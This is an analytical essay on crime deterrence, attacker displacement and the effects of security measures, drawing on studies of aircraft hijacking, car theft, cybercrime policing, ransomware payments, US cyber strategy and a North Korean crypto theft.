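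Even when the threat of punishment works, 100 of the 10,000 people still attack, which is far too many if one success would be a disaster. But the threat cuts the number of attempts a hundredfold, so a defender who also uses layers needs four of them instead of six. Punishment and denial can therefore each reduce how much of the other is needed, as long as the authorities can identify enough offenders to keep the threat believable.

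| Method | Needed for 100 attackers | Needed for 10,000 attackers | Increase | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defence | 4 layers | 6 layers | 1.5 times | A flaw common to all layers |
| Defence for each of 1,000 targets | 4,000 layers | 6,000 layers | 1.5 times | A common flaw, or many more targets |
| Interceptors fired all at once | 400 interceptors | 60,000 interceptors | 150 times | Attacks that cost less than interceptors |
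| Race to find a flaw first | 1,900 times one attacker's search speed | 190,000 times one attacker's search speed | 100 times | Attackers who start searching first |
| Punishment while most people obey | 0.2 punishments a month | 20 punishments a month | 100 times | A crime wave, or offenders nobody can identify |
| Punishment to end a crime wave by force | 20 punishments a month | 2,000 punishments a month | 100 times | Fixed capacity, or offenders nobody can identify |

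## Whether blocked attackers give up or go elsewhere

The calculations so far leave out what attackers do after they meet a good defence. A burglar who can't get into one shop may try the shop next door, and the first shopkeeper will still think the lock worked. Displacement means that a blocked attacker switches to another target, method, time or place. But if burglars can't tell which houses in a street have alarms, an alarm in one house can also make the others safer, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

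### A lock on one shop or a guard on the road

Suppose the attacker from the earlier examples, who expects to lose 30 in penalties and outlay and attacks whenever the expected gain is higher, is a burglar choosing between two shops. Each shop holds goods worth 100, and a break-in at either has a 0.5 chance of success, so the expected gain is 50. The first shopkeeper then buys a lock that cuts the chance to 0.2 and the expected gain to 20. If this were the only shop in town, the burglar would give up. Instead he goes to the second shop, where he can still expect to take 50, so the town loses as much to burglary as before and has also paid for a lock.

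To deter the burglar, both shops need locks. A guard on the only road into town would protect both. If the guard turns back more than 40% of burglars, a break-in at either shop is worth less than 30, and the burglar has no better target to move to.

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, models the same choice for a government facing terrorists. In his baseline case, money spent on one site protects only that site. He then lets the government also spend on border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed.

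*Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell 2009) shows that a defender who can only protect sites one by one, and must spend before the attacker chooses a target, should make the attacker's best option worth as little as possible to him. Suppose the second shop holds goods worth 80, and the town can cut the burglar's chance of success by 30 percentage points in total. If it uses all 30 on the richer shop, the burglar moves to the other one, and the expected loss falls only from 50 to 40. If it uses 19 points on the richer shop and 11 on the poorer one, a break-in at either is worth about 31. Another 3 points, divided correctly between the two shops, would make him give up.

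Spending on defense can also give attackers information. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), Powell considers a defender who knows that one site is weaker than it looks. Extra guards reduce the damage from an attack there, but they may reveal the weak site to the attacker.

These models assume that the attacker has to choose between targets. Someone who can rob only one shop a night will rob another if the first is locked, so a lock on one shop adds to the danger at the rest. But a criminal who sends the same fraudulent email to every address in a country is already attacking everybody, so if one company filters out the emails, nobody else receives any more of them. Displacement is therefore mostly a problem with attackers who are short of time, skill or equipment. Cheap AI labour relaxes those limits, so it could reduce displacement, but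 only by letting attackers target everybody.

Precautions can be worth paying for even if they only send attackers elsewhere. Legal scholars often criticise private precautions that shift crime onto other people, but Mikos argues in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* that the shift can benefit society. If a ransomware gang attacks a furniture shop instead of a hospital, the number of attacks stays the same, but fewer people are likely to die.

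### Hijackers after 1973

Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* counts 8 attempts to hijack American airliners between 1961 and 1967, 124 between 1968 and 1972, and 11 from 1973 to the third quarter of 1976. From 5 January 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons.

Denial may not be the only reason for that, because punishment was getting tougher at about the same time. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers, many of whom had wanted a free trip to Cuba. Hijackers sentenced between 1972 and 1974 got almost 30 years on average.

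Landes tries to separate the effect of airport screening from the effect of a higher risk of capture once a hijacking is under way. He uses the years before 1973 to estimate how the number of hijackings responds to the risk of capture and to sentences. He then forecasts how many hijackings would have happened from 1973 to 1976 without screening if the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level, which he puts at 0.81. He forecasts 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that took place (his conclusion gives the upper figure as 67). He repeats the forecast with the actual chance of capture, which was close to 1, and finds that the higher risk of capture explains part of the difference. He attributes the rest, about 55%, to screening.

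The 55% is a remainder, so it includes the effect of any other change in 1973 that his equations miss. It may also be too low, because screening raised the risk of capture as well. A hijacker who has passed through a metal detector is probably unarmed, which makes him easier for the crew to overpower. Some of the fall reflects failed attempts rather than deterrence, because the official figures leave out anyone whom guards caught before the security gate.

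Hijacking might also have been a fad that was about to end anyway. Landes tests this by using hijackings in other countries as a measure of the fad. Foreign and American hijackings did tend to rise and fall together. But the risk of capture in the United States still had a strong effect on American hijackings after he controlled for foreign ones, and it had no significant effect on foreign hijackings. He estimates that halving the fad between 1968 and 1972 would have prevented 19 to 23 American hijackings, while raising the chance of capture from 0.45 to 0.8 would have prevented 68 to 78.

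Landes puts the extra cost of screening over the period at $194 million, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking deterred, excluding the time passengers spent in queues. This was about 26 cents per passenger, which was worth paying only if being hijacked was at least as bad as losing $77,000 to $219,000. After September 2001, few people would have set the harm that low.

Screening is a defence like locks, because its cost grows with the number of passengers and hardly at all with the number of hijackers. But unlike air marshals, who rode only on selected flights, screening covered every American airliner, so a hijacker couldn't avoid it by choosing another flight.

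In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) studied 826 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985 and measured the time from each attempt to the next. After the United States tightened airport security in early 1973, the rate of new attempts was about 80% lower on flights from American airports and about 48% lower on flights from other countries, other things being equal. They found no sign that American airport security had shifted hijackings to other countries.

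Dugan and colleagues can't tell which measure reduced hijackings. Metal detectors, the agreement with Cuba and police at checkpoints all came within about a month of each other, so the researchers had to analyze them together. An earlier order, in January 1972, required airlines to screen passengers more tightly but let them choose how, and it didn't reduce hijackings of American flights. Dugan and colleagues suggest that potential hijackers were less likely to know about this order than about metal detectors.

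The 1973 measures cut the rate of new hijacking attempts by non-terrorists by about 63%. For terrorists the estimated cut was 47%, but with only 123 such cases it wasn't statistically significant, and the true effect could have been anything from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. The difference between the two groups is also well within the range of chance, so the data don't support the conclusion that screening fails to deter terrorists. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the new rules applied. Most of the others began at airports that installed metal detectors later, if at all.

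### Imitation and the methods terrorists used instead

Hijackers copied one another, which made screening more valuable. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an airline and parachuted out of the plane, and nobody ever found him. According to Landes, 17 people later tried the same thing and all failed. A change to the rear doors of the planes they used stopped the doors opening in flight and made the jump far more dangerous.

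Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts became more frequent after a run of successful hijackings but not after a run of attempts in general. They also describe Holden's earlier estimate that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to about two more attempts. Dugan and colleagues estimate that 30% of attempts on American flights succeeded before the 1973 measures and 5% after. At the 30% rate, each attempt would lead to 0.6 more on average, and those would lead to others, for a total of 2.5 including the first. At 5%, the total would be only about 1.1. This calculation is rough because the success rates cover all motives, while Holden's estimate covers only hijackings for ransom. But it shows how blocking one hijacker can prevent attempts by people who would have copied him.

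Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* studied quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical method that allows each type of attack to affect the others. It found that after airports installed metal detectors, skyjackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists held hostages in a building increased. An earlier paper, Sandler, Enders and Cauley's *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990), had found a similar shift to other hostage-taking. It also found that international agreements against terrorism made no discernible difference.

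Enders compares terrorist groups with businesses. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, he says that when one type of attack starts to require more resources, a rational group will switch to a similar type. For example, a group that seizes hostages to get prisoners released can seize them on a plane or in an embassy.

Most hijackers of the time couldn't easily switch to another kind of attack. Someone who wanted to get to Cuba couldn't do it by kidnapping a businessman, and a man who hoped to copy Cooper had no obvious alternative. The amount of displacement depends on whether another method serves the same purpose with similar effort and risk. Most hijackers in Dugan and colleagues' data weren't terrorists, so the shift that Enders and Sandler found doesn't cancel the benefit of screening. Even among terrorists, the shift may not have cancelled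 the benefit, since a hijacked airliner can hold hundreds of hostages and a kidnapping usually involves one or two.

A systematic review of counterterrorism research, summarised by Public Safety Canada, similarly concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings but that terrorists may switch to other attacks. The review also found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism policy, so these studies are close to the best evidence available.

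### Hidden trackers and visible locks

Data on car theft are much better than data on terrorism, because car thieves are more numerous and insurers count what they steal. The most useful comparison is between visible and hidden protection.

The Club is a metal bar that locks a car's steering wheel, and a thief can see it through the window. In a newspaper article quoted in Schneier's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures* (2005), the economist Barry Nalebuff says of the Club's effect on crime, "It just shifts it to the next person." His claim is plausible, but it is an opinion rather than a measured result.

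Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the company switches it on and the police follow the signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, compared theft rates as Lojack became available in different American cities. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that thefts fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other crime hardly changed, so thieves don't seem to have turned to burglary or robbery.

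A car tracker works mainly through punishment, by making it possible to identify and reach the thief, at least if he is still with the car. It doesn't stop him from driving the car away, but it reduces his gain, because he may lose the car before he can sell it.

Only a small share of cars needs a hidden tracker if the thieves are professionals. Suppose one car in 50 has one. A thief who steals 100 cars a year has an 87% chance of taking at least one with a tracker. Repeated attempts usually favour attackers, but here they raise the thief's risk. If a hundred teenagers steal one car each, each faces a risk of only 2%, which most people would ignore. Hidden trackers therefore work much better against a few frequent thieves than against many occasional ones.

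Ayres and Levitt estimate that an owner who buys a Lojack gets less than a tenth of the total benefit, with most of the rest going to other car owners. In high-crime areas, an extra unit was worth up to 15 times its cost to society, but people had little reason to buy one. The incentives are reversed for the Club, because the buyer gets the whole benefit and, if Nalebuff is right, somebody else bears part of the cost.

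A natural experiment in Mexico shows what happens when thieves know which cars have trackers. From 2001, Ford fitted free Lojack trackers to certain models sold in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to follow thefts by model and state. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by 52%, but this was only about 22 a year because fewer had been stolen there to begin with. So 18% of the reduction came from thefts moving to other states. In the nearest third of those states, the risk to these models more than doubled.

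Thieves crossed state borders to steal the same car model, but didn't clearly switch to other models in the same state. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks this is because many of them were stealing for parts, and a garage that needs a Ford door can't use one from a Nissan.

His figure of 18% is uncertain. Thieves in the four states took about 3,900 cars of other models a year, so a rise of only 3% would have cancelled the whole benefit. The best estimate is that these thefts fell by 8%, but the margin of error includes a 3% rise. Total displacement seems unlikely, but the study can't quite rule it out.

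### Immobilisers and the Kia thefts

An engine immobiliser is an electronic lock that stops a car from starting without the right key. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in all new cars, so van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, could study a protection that spread by law rather than because worried owners bought it. The published version of their paper, *The engine immobiliser*, estimates that the device cut car theft by about 40% after allowing for thieves who moved on to cars without it. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros, which is much less than most cars are worth.

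The law helped limit displacement. Thieves could still steal older cars, but every year more of those went to the scrapyard, and no new unprotected ones replaced them.

The United States had no law requiring immobilisers, and Hyundai and Kia left them out of many of their cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by American insurers, found that immobilisers were standard on only 26% of the two makes' 2015 models, compared with 96% of other manufacturers'. Thieves in Milwaukee found a quick way to start the unprotected cars, and in 2022 teenagers across the country learned it from videos on TikTok and YouTube. According to the institute, the rate of theft claims for the two makes rose more than tenfold between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2023.

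The cars had been just as easy to steal for years, but only a few thieves had known how. Thousands of amateurs then learned how from the publicity, much as Cooper's escape had given other people the idea of using a parachute.

In February 2023 the companies began offering a free software update that prevents a locked car from starting without its key. The institute later found that thefts of whole vehicles were 64% less common among cars with the update than among similar cars without it. Displacement can make such a comparison overstate how many thefts the update prevented. Suppose two equal groups of cars each suffer 100 thefts a year, and updating the first group leads thieves to steal 30 fewer cars from it and 30 more from the second. The first group then has 70 thefts and the second has 130, so the updated cars have 46% fewer thefts than the others even though the total is still 200.

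The companies also supplied window stickers so that a thief would know about the update before breaking the glass. A sticker is a good idea for the individual owner, but it also helps thieves find the cars that still lack the update.

National totals avoid this problem. The National Insurance Crime Bureau, another insurers' body, counted about 17% fewer vehicle thefts in the United States in 2024 than in 2023. That is consistent with many of the thieves giving up. But other types of crime were falling too, and we can't tell from the total how much of the decline was due to the update.

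### How much crime moves on average

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for example by improving locks or street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. Displacement, where crime moves elsewhere, appeared in 26% of the checks, and diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls beyond the project's target, appeared in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

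The two percentages show that complete displacement is unusual, so for most ordinary crime it is wrong to assume that a blocked criminal always goes elsewhere. They don't show that the two effects cancel out, because they count how often each effect appeared and not how large it was.

Most of this research, however, covers nearby streets over fairly short periods. In *To catch a thief*, Bandyopadhyay, Cabrales and Das (2026) point out that the medium and long term are much less well studied, and criminals may need time to find new places. They also mention a London scheme in which officers patrolled bus stops for 15 minutes three times a day. Bus drivers reported 37% fewer incidents, while victims in nearby areas reported 25% more. One figure can't be subtracted from the other because they come from different people and places.

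Bandyopadhyay and colleagues model criminals who choose which area to work in and share what there is to steal there. They conclude that police should divide their time in proportion to the value of what can be stolen in each area, not the number of crimes. If one district has three times as much worth stealing as another, it should get three times the policing, even if recorded crime is the same in both. The crime figures already reflect where the police were last year and where criminals went in response. They suggest that the "areas" in the model could also represent types of crime, or online and offline offending.

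Distance probably explains much of the reluctance to move. A burglar knows his own neighbourhood and takes more risk in an unfamiliar one, whereas a hacker can switch from a company in Ohio to one in Portugal without travelling. The averages from street crime are therefore likely to understate displacement among hackers who pick their victims one at a time.

### Capable attackers and amateurs

A more serious worry is that denial may teach attackers new skills. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked on missile defences, but each also developed ways around them, such as missiles with several warheads, decoys and warheads that could change course. A country that had relied on one type of weapon ended up with several. If blocking one method makes a terrorist group learn three others, it may be more dangerous afterwards, especially if the new skills are useful for many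 kinds of attack.

Whether a small attacker who is blocked switches to another method depends largely on what switching costs. Suppose learning a new method costs 500 in time and equipment, and each attack with it brings in 20 on average. A gang that plans 200 attacks would bring in 4,000, so it should learn the method. Someone who plans only one attack would lose 480, so they should give up. The objection that blocked attackers go elsewhere is therefore strongest for states and professional gangs, and weakest for people who attack rarely.

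Professional car thieves have adapted. *Vehicle immobilization revisited*, a conference talk on car security, reports that several tools for getting past electronic locks are on the market. Even so, van Ours and Vollaard's estimate of a 40% fall in theft already includes the effect of thieves' attempts to adapt, so many less skilled thieves evidently didn't find a way round the immobiliser.

Amateurs can change methods too if the new one is easy enough. Dugan and colleagues count 20 hijackings in the United States in 1980 and 21 in 1983, years after metal detectors had nearly ended hijacking there. Several of these hijackers were Cuban refugees who wanted to go home, and they threatened the crews with bottles of petrol, which metal detectors can't find. They got the idea from the news and needed no training or laboratory to carry it out.

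The hijackers of September 2001 were far more capable, and they found a larger gap in the defenses. They carried short knives and relied on the crews' expectation that hijackers wanted a destination or a ransom. The official definition that Dugan and colleagues use would count those attacks as failures, because the hijackers didn't land the planes or parachute out of them. A defender who judged airport security by that definition would have missed the change in what attackers wanted.

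AI could make blocked amateurs more likely to switch methods, as professionals do. If software can work out a new method and guide someone through it, the cost of switching might fall from 500 to 10, and then even a person planning a single attack worth 20 has a reason to switch. Tools that criminals sell to one another have the same effect. The studies of hijacking and car theft come from a time when a blocked amateur usually had to find another method alone or wait for somebody to publicise one, so their reassuring results may be a poor guide to attackers with an expert assistant.

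Defenders can reduce the problem of attackers switching methods by protecting what those methods have in common. A bank can filter fraudulent emails, but the fraudster may telephone instead. Delaying large transfers to new accounts makes both methods less profitable, along with others that nobody has thought of yet.

When that isn't possible, the order in which a defender blocks methods matters. Displacement is a gain if attackers switch to a milder method, as in Mikos's argument about victims, and a loss if they switch to a more harmful one. A thief who can't start a parked car might take one from its driver at gunpoint, so a city that makes parked cars harder to steal may need to make robbery riskier at the same time.

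## The record of punishing and disrupting cybercriminals

Hackers who can't get into one company can try another. Imprisoning them avoids this displacement altogether, as long as nobody takes their place. This is one reason to spend more on detectives, and some of the most respected cybercrime researchers think governments have spent far too little on them.

### The case for catching them

The computer scientist Ross Anderson and colleagues made this argument in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry wanted better figures after sceptics attacked an estimate that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year. Anderson's group estimated that criminals earned perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen per year from purely online crimes such as selling fake antivirus software. Protection, cleaning up infected computers and other indirect costs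 came to at least ten times as much.

Very little of that money went to the police. The estimates of worldwide spending are $3.4 billion on antivirus software, $1 billion on repairing software flaws and $10 billion on companies' other defences. Law enforcement got about $400 million, or one dollar for every 36 spent on the other three. These figures are rough. The one for law enforcement, for example, is based on the assumptions that American states spent as much as the federal government and that the United States did half the world's cyber policing. But spending on ordinary crime was divided far more evenly in Canada in 2003, when the criminal justice system cost $13 billion and private protection $10 billion.

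Anderson and colleagues also thought that a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents, so arresting them could do far more good than telling the public to buy antivirus software. Published statistics overcounted attackers and fraudulent websites, which led some police forces to believe the problem was too big and diffuse for them. If Anderson and colleagues are right, enforcement swamping isn't much of a danger, because even a small police unit can pursue a few dozen gangs. They concluded that society should perhaps spend less on protection and certainly "an awful lot more on catching and punishing the perpetrators".

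The group's follow-up seven years later, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), reached much the same conclusion, although about half of all property crime had by then moved online. It added that the authorities were particularly bad at prosecuting people who run the infrastructure that other criminals use. In *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a summary on their blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers wrote that most cybercriminals "operate with impunity".

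Spammers earn little partly because filters stop most spam, so comparing what criminals earn with what everyone else spends on protection doesn't show that the protection is wasteful. A government needs to know how much crime another million dollars would prevent if it went to detectives instead of filters, and neither study measured that. The 2012 study also noted that criminals and their victims often live in different countries, an obstacle that money alone won't remove. Anderson and colleagues thought arresting spammers made more sense than filtering their emails, but Russia hadn't cooperated enough for anyone to do it.

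### Whether there are still only a few offenders

A few offenders still do much of the harm, measured by money stolen. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, reports that North Korea took about 59% of the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025. Its share of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 is almost 90%, according to figures in Greig (2026), *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

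The claim looks weaker if we count people. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment, often buy access to companies from the hackers who broke into them, known as "initial access brokers". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, cites data showing that the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. The number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025. If buyers wanted more access and the price still fell, breaking in must have become much easier. The Record's report attributes this to AI and the trade in stolen passwords.

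Many more people can probably take part in cybercrime now than in 2012, even though a few groups still account for most of the losses in some kinds of crime. The argument for policing also depends on the police being able to reach those few groups, and they can't reach North Korea's hackers.

### Arrests, sentences, seizures and warnings

Researchers have measured the effect of police action most carefully for booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it drops offline. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many of the customers are teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games. Researchers can count the attacks without relying on victims' reports, because booters often bounce their traffic off other people's computers, and some of those computers are decoys that the researchers run.

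Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used these records to estimate the trend and seasonal pattern in attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. They then found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected number, and each began close to a police action, a court case or the closure of a market. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used similar methods on two later waves of website seizures.

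The last column of the table is the size of each fall multiplied by its duration. For instance, a 30% fall that lasts 10 weeks prevents as many attacks as a complete stop for three weeks.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
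| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | None | About 0 |
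| British warning adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stopped in the UK | About 6 months | Not comparable |

Arrests did little on their own. Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's summary of the research puts their effect at about two weeks. The vDOS case suggests that catching a few key people is not enough. The site had tens of thousands of users and reportedly earned more than $600,000 in two years. Police arrested the two Israeli men alleged to run it in September 2016, but none of the five falls began then.

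The table makes sentencing look more effective than it was, because it leaves out the sentences that made no difference. For example, a British court sentenced the operator of another booter to two years in April 2017, and no fall followed. Collier and colleagues conclude that well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. The largest fall in the table did follow a sentencing, but the offender got community service and six months' home confinement, and other police actions took place at about the same time. Both facts make it hard to attribute the fall to the severity of the punishment.

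The longest fall in attacks came after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its section for booters. It did so after its owner had a telephone conversation with an FBI agent, which may have taken fewer resources than any other action. Many booters had found their customers in that section, so the closure hurt all of them.

Collier and colleagues found the falls in attacks first and then looked for matching events among more than a dozen, so some of the matches could be luck. The differences between countries make that less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but not clearly in Russia, which doesn't usually extradite its citizens. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge.

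Displacement is harder to rule out. After the FBI's action in December 2018, the number of attacks recorded by decoy computers stayed fairly flat into the spring, but the booters' own attack counters started rising again in March. Collier and colleagues think booters were moving to networks of hijacked machines, whose attacks the decoys can't detect.

### Frightened customers and missing websites

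Seizing a booter can reduce attacks by frightening its customers or by leaving them with nowhere to buy an attack. The British adverts show the effect of fear alone, because they left every booter running. From December 2017, the National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with serious and organised crime, paid for Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal.

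During 2017, attacks on British targets had been growing about 60% as fast as attacks on American ones. While the adverts ran, growth in Britain stopped and growth in the United States sped up. Vu and colleagues say the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, which makes it good value. But they report that the effect vanished soon after the adverts ended, and that similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

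The adverts raised viewers' estimates of *q*, the chance of punishment, without making anyone more likely to be caught. Publicity about drunk driving has a similar effect for a while. The adverts probably worked because many customers had wrongly believed that using a booter was legal. Ransomware gangs already know they are breaking the law, so adverts couldn't deter them in the same way.

In December 2022, the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those in operation. The NCA had also set up fake booters, which let customers register and then warned them that they had been dealing with the police. Just over half of the seized booters came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but they got 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before. Some customers were probably scared off, while others may just not have found the new addresses.

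What people wrote is better evidence of fear. Some users of HackForums discussed being arrested and warned each other about the fake sites. Five years earlier, users had mostly talked about how unskilled and overstretched the British police were. One operator called the income from booting risky and unsustainable. Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned.

Even so, the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. New booters opened, and the two largest survivors, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, kept running throughout. When the FBI seized 13 more domains in May 2023, all the booters came back, typically within two days, and attacks didn't clearly fall. The operators who scared easily had probably already left. The effect of the first wave may be smaller than it looks, since attacks often drop around Christmas anyway.

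If each wave of seizures works for six weeks, the police would need nearly nine waves a year to keep attacks down, and judging by the second wave, later ones would probably achieve less. Vu and colleagues still think seizures are worthwhile, particularly before school holidays, when attacks peak. They would also count it as a success if booting became a crime that only a few skilled people could commit, rather than a service any teenager could buy. That would restore the conditions under which Anderson's argument is strongest.

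### LockBit and the victims who stopped paying

In February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and police from several other countries seized the servers of LockBit, one of the most prolific ransomware groups. Vu and colleagues note that LockBit resurfaced a week later. In May the authorities named its alleged leader, a Russian whom they can't arrest while he stays in Russia.

A criminal service can come back online without recovering its business, as the booters with few visitors found. LockBit depended on other criminals, who rented its software and gave it a share of the ransoms. Those partners had to trust a group whose records the police had just read. The damage to LockBit may therefore have been much greater than a one-week closure suggests. But some of its partners could have moved to other gangs, so a fall in LockBit's income wouldn't prove that there was less ransomware overall.

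Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that victims paid all ransomware gangs a total of about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, even though the gangs claimed 50% more victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* says that the 2025 figure will probably approach or pass $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments. That would erase the decline, but payments would still have grown less than the number of claimed victims.

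According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. For every 100 organisations that gangs attacked in 2024, they attacked 150 in 2025, but the number that paid fell from 64 to 43. Gangs made up some of the loss through larger payments, as the median rose by 368% to nearly $60,000. Their average income per claimed attack still fell by about 39%, or by a third if total payments for 2025 reach $900 million.

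If gangs were afraid of arrest or short of servers, they would attack less. If victims refuse to pay, gangs earn less per attack but can keep attacking. The 2025 figures fit refusal to pay, which is a form of denial, much better than fear or a shortage of servers. They don't show that police action failed, because there might have been even more attacks without it. The figures are also unreliable because gangs sometimes invent victims, which makes attacks look more common and payment look rarer.

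Police action may have encouraged victims to refuse to pay ransoms. The UK's National Crime Agency found data on LockBit's servers from victims who had paid, although ransomware gangs promise to delete stolen data in return for payment. Companies that know this have less reason to pay.

Attacks rose even though each one earned less, possibly because each one also cost less to carry out. The price of access fell by more than two thirds between 2023 and 2026, so a gang could lose 39% of its income per attack and still find the next attack worthwhile. Chainalysis called the fall in payments "a major win", and it probably is one against the gangs' finances. It does less for a hospital that refuses to pay and has to cancel operations while it restores its computers.

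### The American strategy and persistent engagement

On 6 March 2026 the White House published an executive order on cybercrime and a new national cyber strategy with only five pages of text. In the first of the strategy's six parts, "Shape Adversary Behavior", the administration promises to use offensive cyber operations and other kinds of national power to increase the consequences for attackers. The law firm Sidley, in *The New Cyber Doctrine of the United States* (2026), describes this as a move from managing risk to imposing it on adversaries. The strategy still includes denial, since other parts deal with securing government networks and critical infrastructure.

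The executive order is more concrete. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting cybercrime and fraud, and to recommend a programme for returning seized money to victims. It also directs the secretary of state to demand that foreign governments act against criminal organisations on their territory. This demand is a form of indirect deterrence, which governments also use against states that shelter terrorists. It addresses the problem that Anderson and colleagues ran into with Russian spammers.

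The strategy is vague about who will do what. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that it was released without the action plan officials had promised. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, complained in Defense One's *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats* (2026) that the strategy lacked "even the most basic blueprint".

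Readers also disagree about what the strategy means for private companies, which would get incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". The Congressional Research Service reads this as suggesting that companies will confront hackers directly, and asks who would vet the companies and approve their targets. Sidley says the strategy doesn't permit companies to hack back. It points out that they can already disrupt criminals lawfully, as Google did in January 2026 when it acted against IPIDEA, a network that routes traffic through people's home internet connections.

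The emphasis on offence continues a doctrine called persistent engagement, which the United States adopted in 2018. It calls for American forces to operate against adversaries in cyberspace continuously, instead of waiting to retaliate after a serious attack. A related idea, "defend forward", means stopping hackers close to where they operate, before they reach American networks. Neither idea depends on frightening attackers into stopping. Supporters of persistent engagement want a steady series of small advantages, such as disabling a server or exposing a hacking tool so that victims can recognise it.

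Erica Lonergan, the political scientist who co-wrote *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, argues in RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* (2026) that the new strategy leaves the relation between this doctrine and deterrence unresolved. The title of the strategy's first part and the phrase "imposing consequences" imply that the United States can change what attackers choose to do. But much of that part is about detecting and defeating attackers, which would be useful even if their choices stayed the same.

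Disrupting gangs can conflict with deterring them. A ransomware gang that expected American forces to wreck its servers twice a year whatever it did would gain nothing by sparing hospitals. To deter attacks on hospitals, the United States might have to hit the gangs responsible much harder and leave other gangs alone for a while, which would reduce overall disruption.

The aims also need different tests. Deterrence should reduce the number of attempts, while disruption could be working even if attempts rise, as long as the gangs achieve less with each one. If a government doesn't choose between these tests in advance, it can count almost any result as a success.

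James Lewis, another contributor to the RUSI collection, thinks private disruption might work against criminals but expects it to fail against states. A state carried out the largest theft of 2026.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency within minutes from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). Because attribution was quick, the difficulty of choosing among many suspects hardly arose.

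Naming the culprit has made little difference because the American authorities can't reach the hackers and North Korea won't hand them over. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, so the United States has few more to threaten, and its nuclear weapons make a military response very dangerous. The FBI had also blamed TraderTraitor for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from the company KelpDAO in April 2026. Greig reports that the average loss in a North Korean cryptocurrency hack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026.

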